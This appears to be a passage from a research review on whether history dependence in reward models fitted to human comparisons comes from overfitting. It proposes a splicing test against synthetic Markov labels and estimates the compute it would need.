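No published study appears to measure how often memory in reward models fitted to human comparisons results from overfitting. None of the four studies here compares models with and without memory by held-out log-likelihood in its main results. Yuan and colleagues plot their reward models' accuracy in predicting labels during training and describe it as high and stable, but accuracy could be high whether or not the memory results from overfitting. The delivery-van study reports held-out loss on human labels, but neither of the models it compares has memory.

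The scripted experiments come closest, but the researchers only trained agents on the fitted models and didn't check whether the rewards depended on history. The transformer's high scores on scripted maze labels could come from a reward that ignores the past, or from one that depends heavily on the past in spurious ways but still happens to guide the agent well.

We could directly check whether a fitted transformer's reward depends on history by keeping the current step, replacing the steps before it with steps from other segments, and recording how much the reward changes. Some of these spliced histories would be physically impossible, so the size of the change would mean little by itself. We would need to compare it with the change in a second transformer, fitted to synthetic Markov labels for the same pairs. If the reward changed just as much in the second transformer, the change in the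 first would not be evidence of memory in the labelers.

The smallest data sets may be too small to answer the question. With 100 comparisons, even AIC often fails to detect a single step of memory, and the transformer can look back over 100 steps. The large mazes, with 1,000 comparisons each, are more promising.

The labels already exist, and the computing time is manageable because the test doesn't involve training any agents. Kim and colleagues fitted their transformer to 1,000 maze comparisons in less than ten minutes on a single graphics card. Ten-fold cross-validation on the human labels and on 20 sets of synthetic Markov labels would take 210 such fits, or at most 35 hours. Tuning the settings inside each fold would multiply the total, but the fits could run in parallel.
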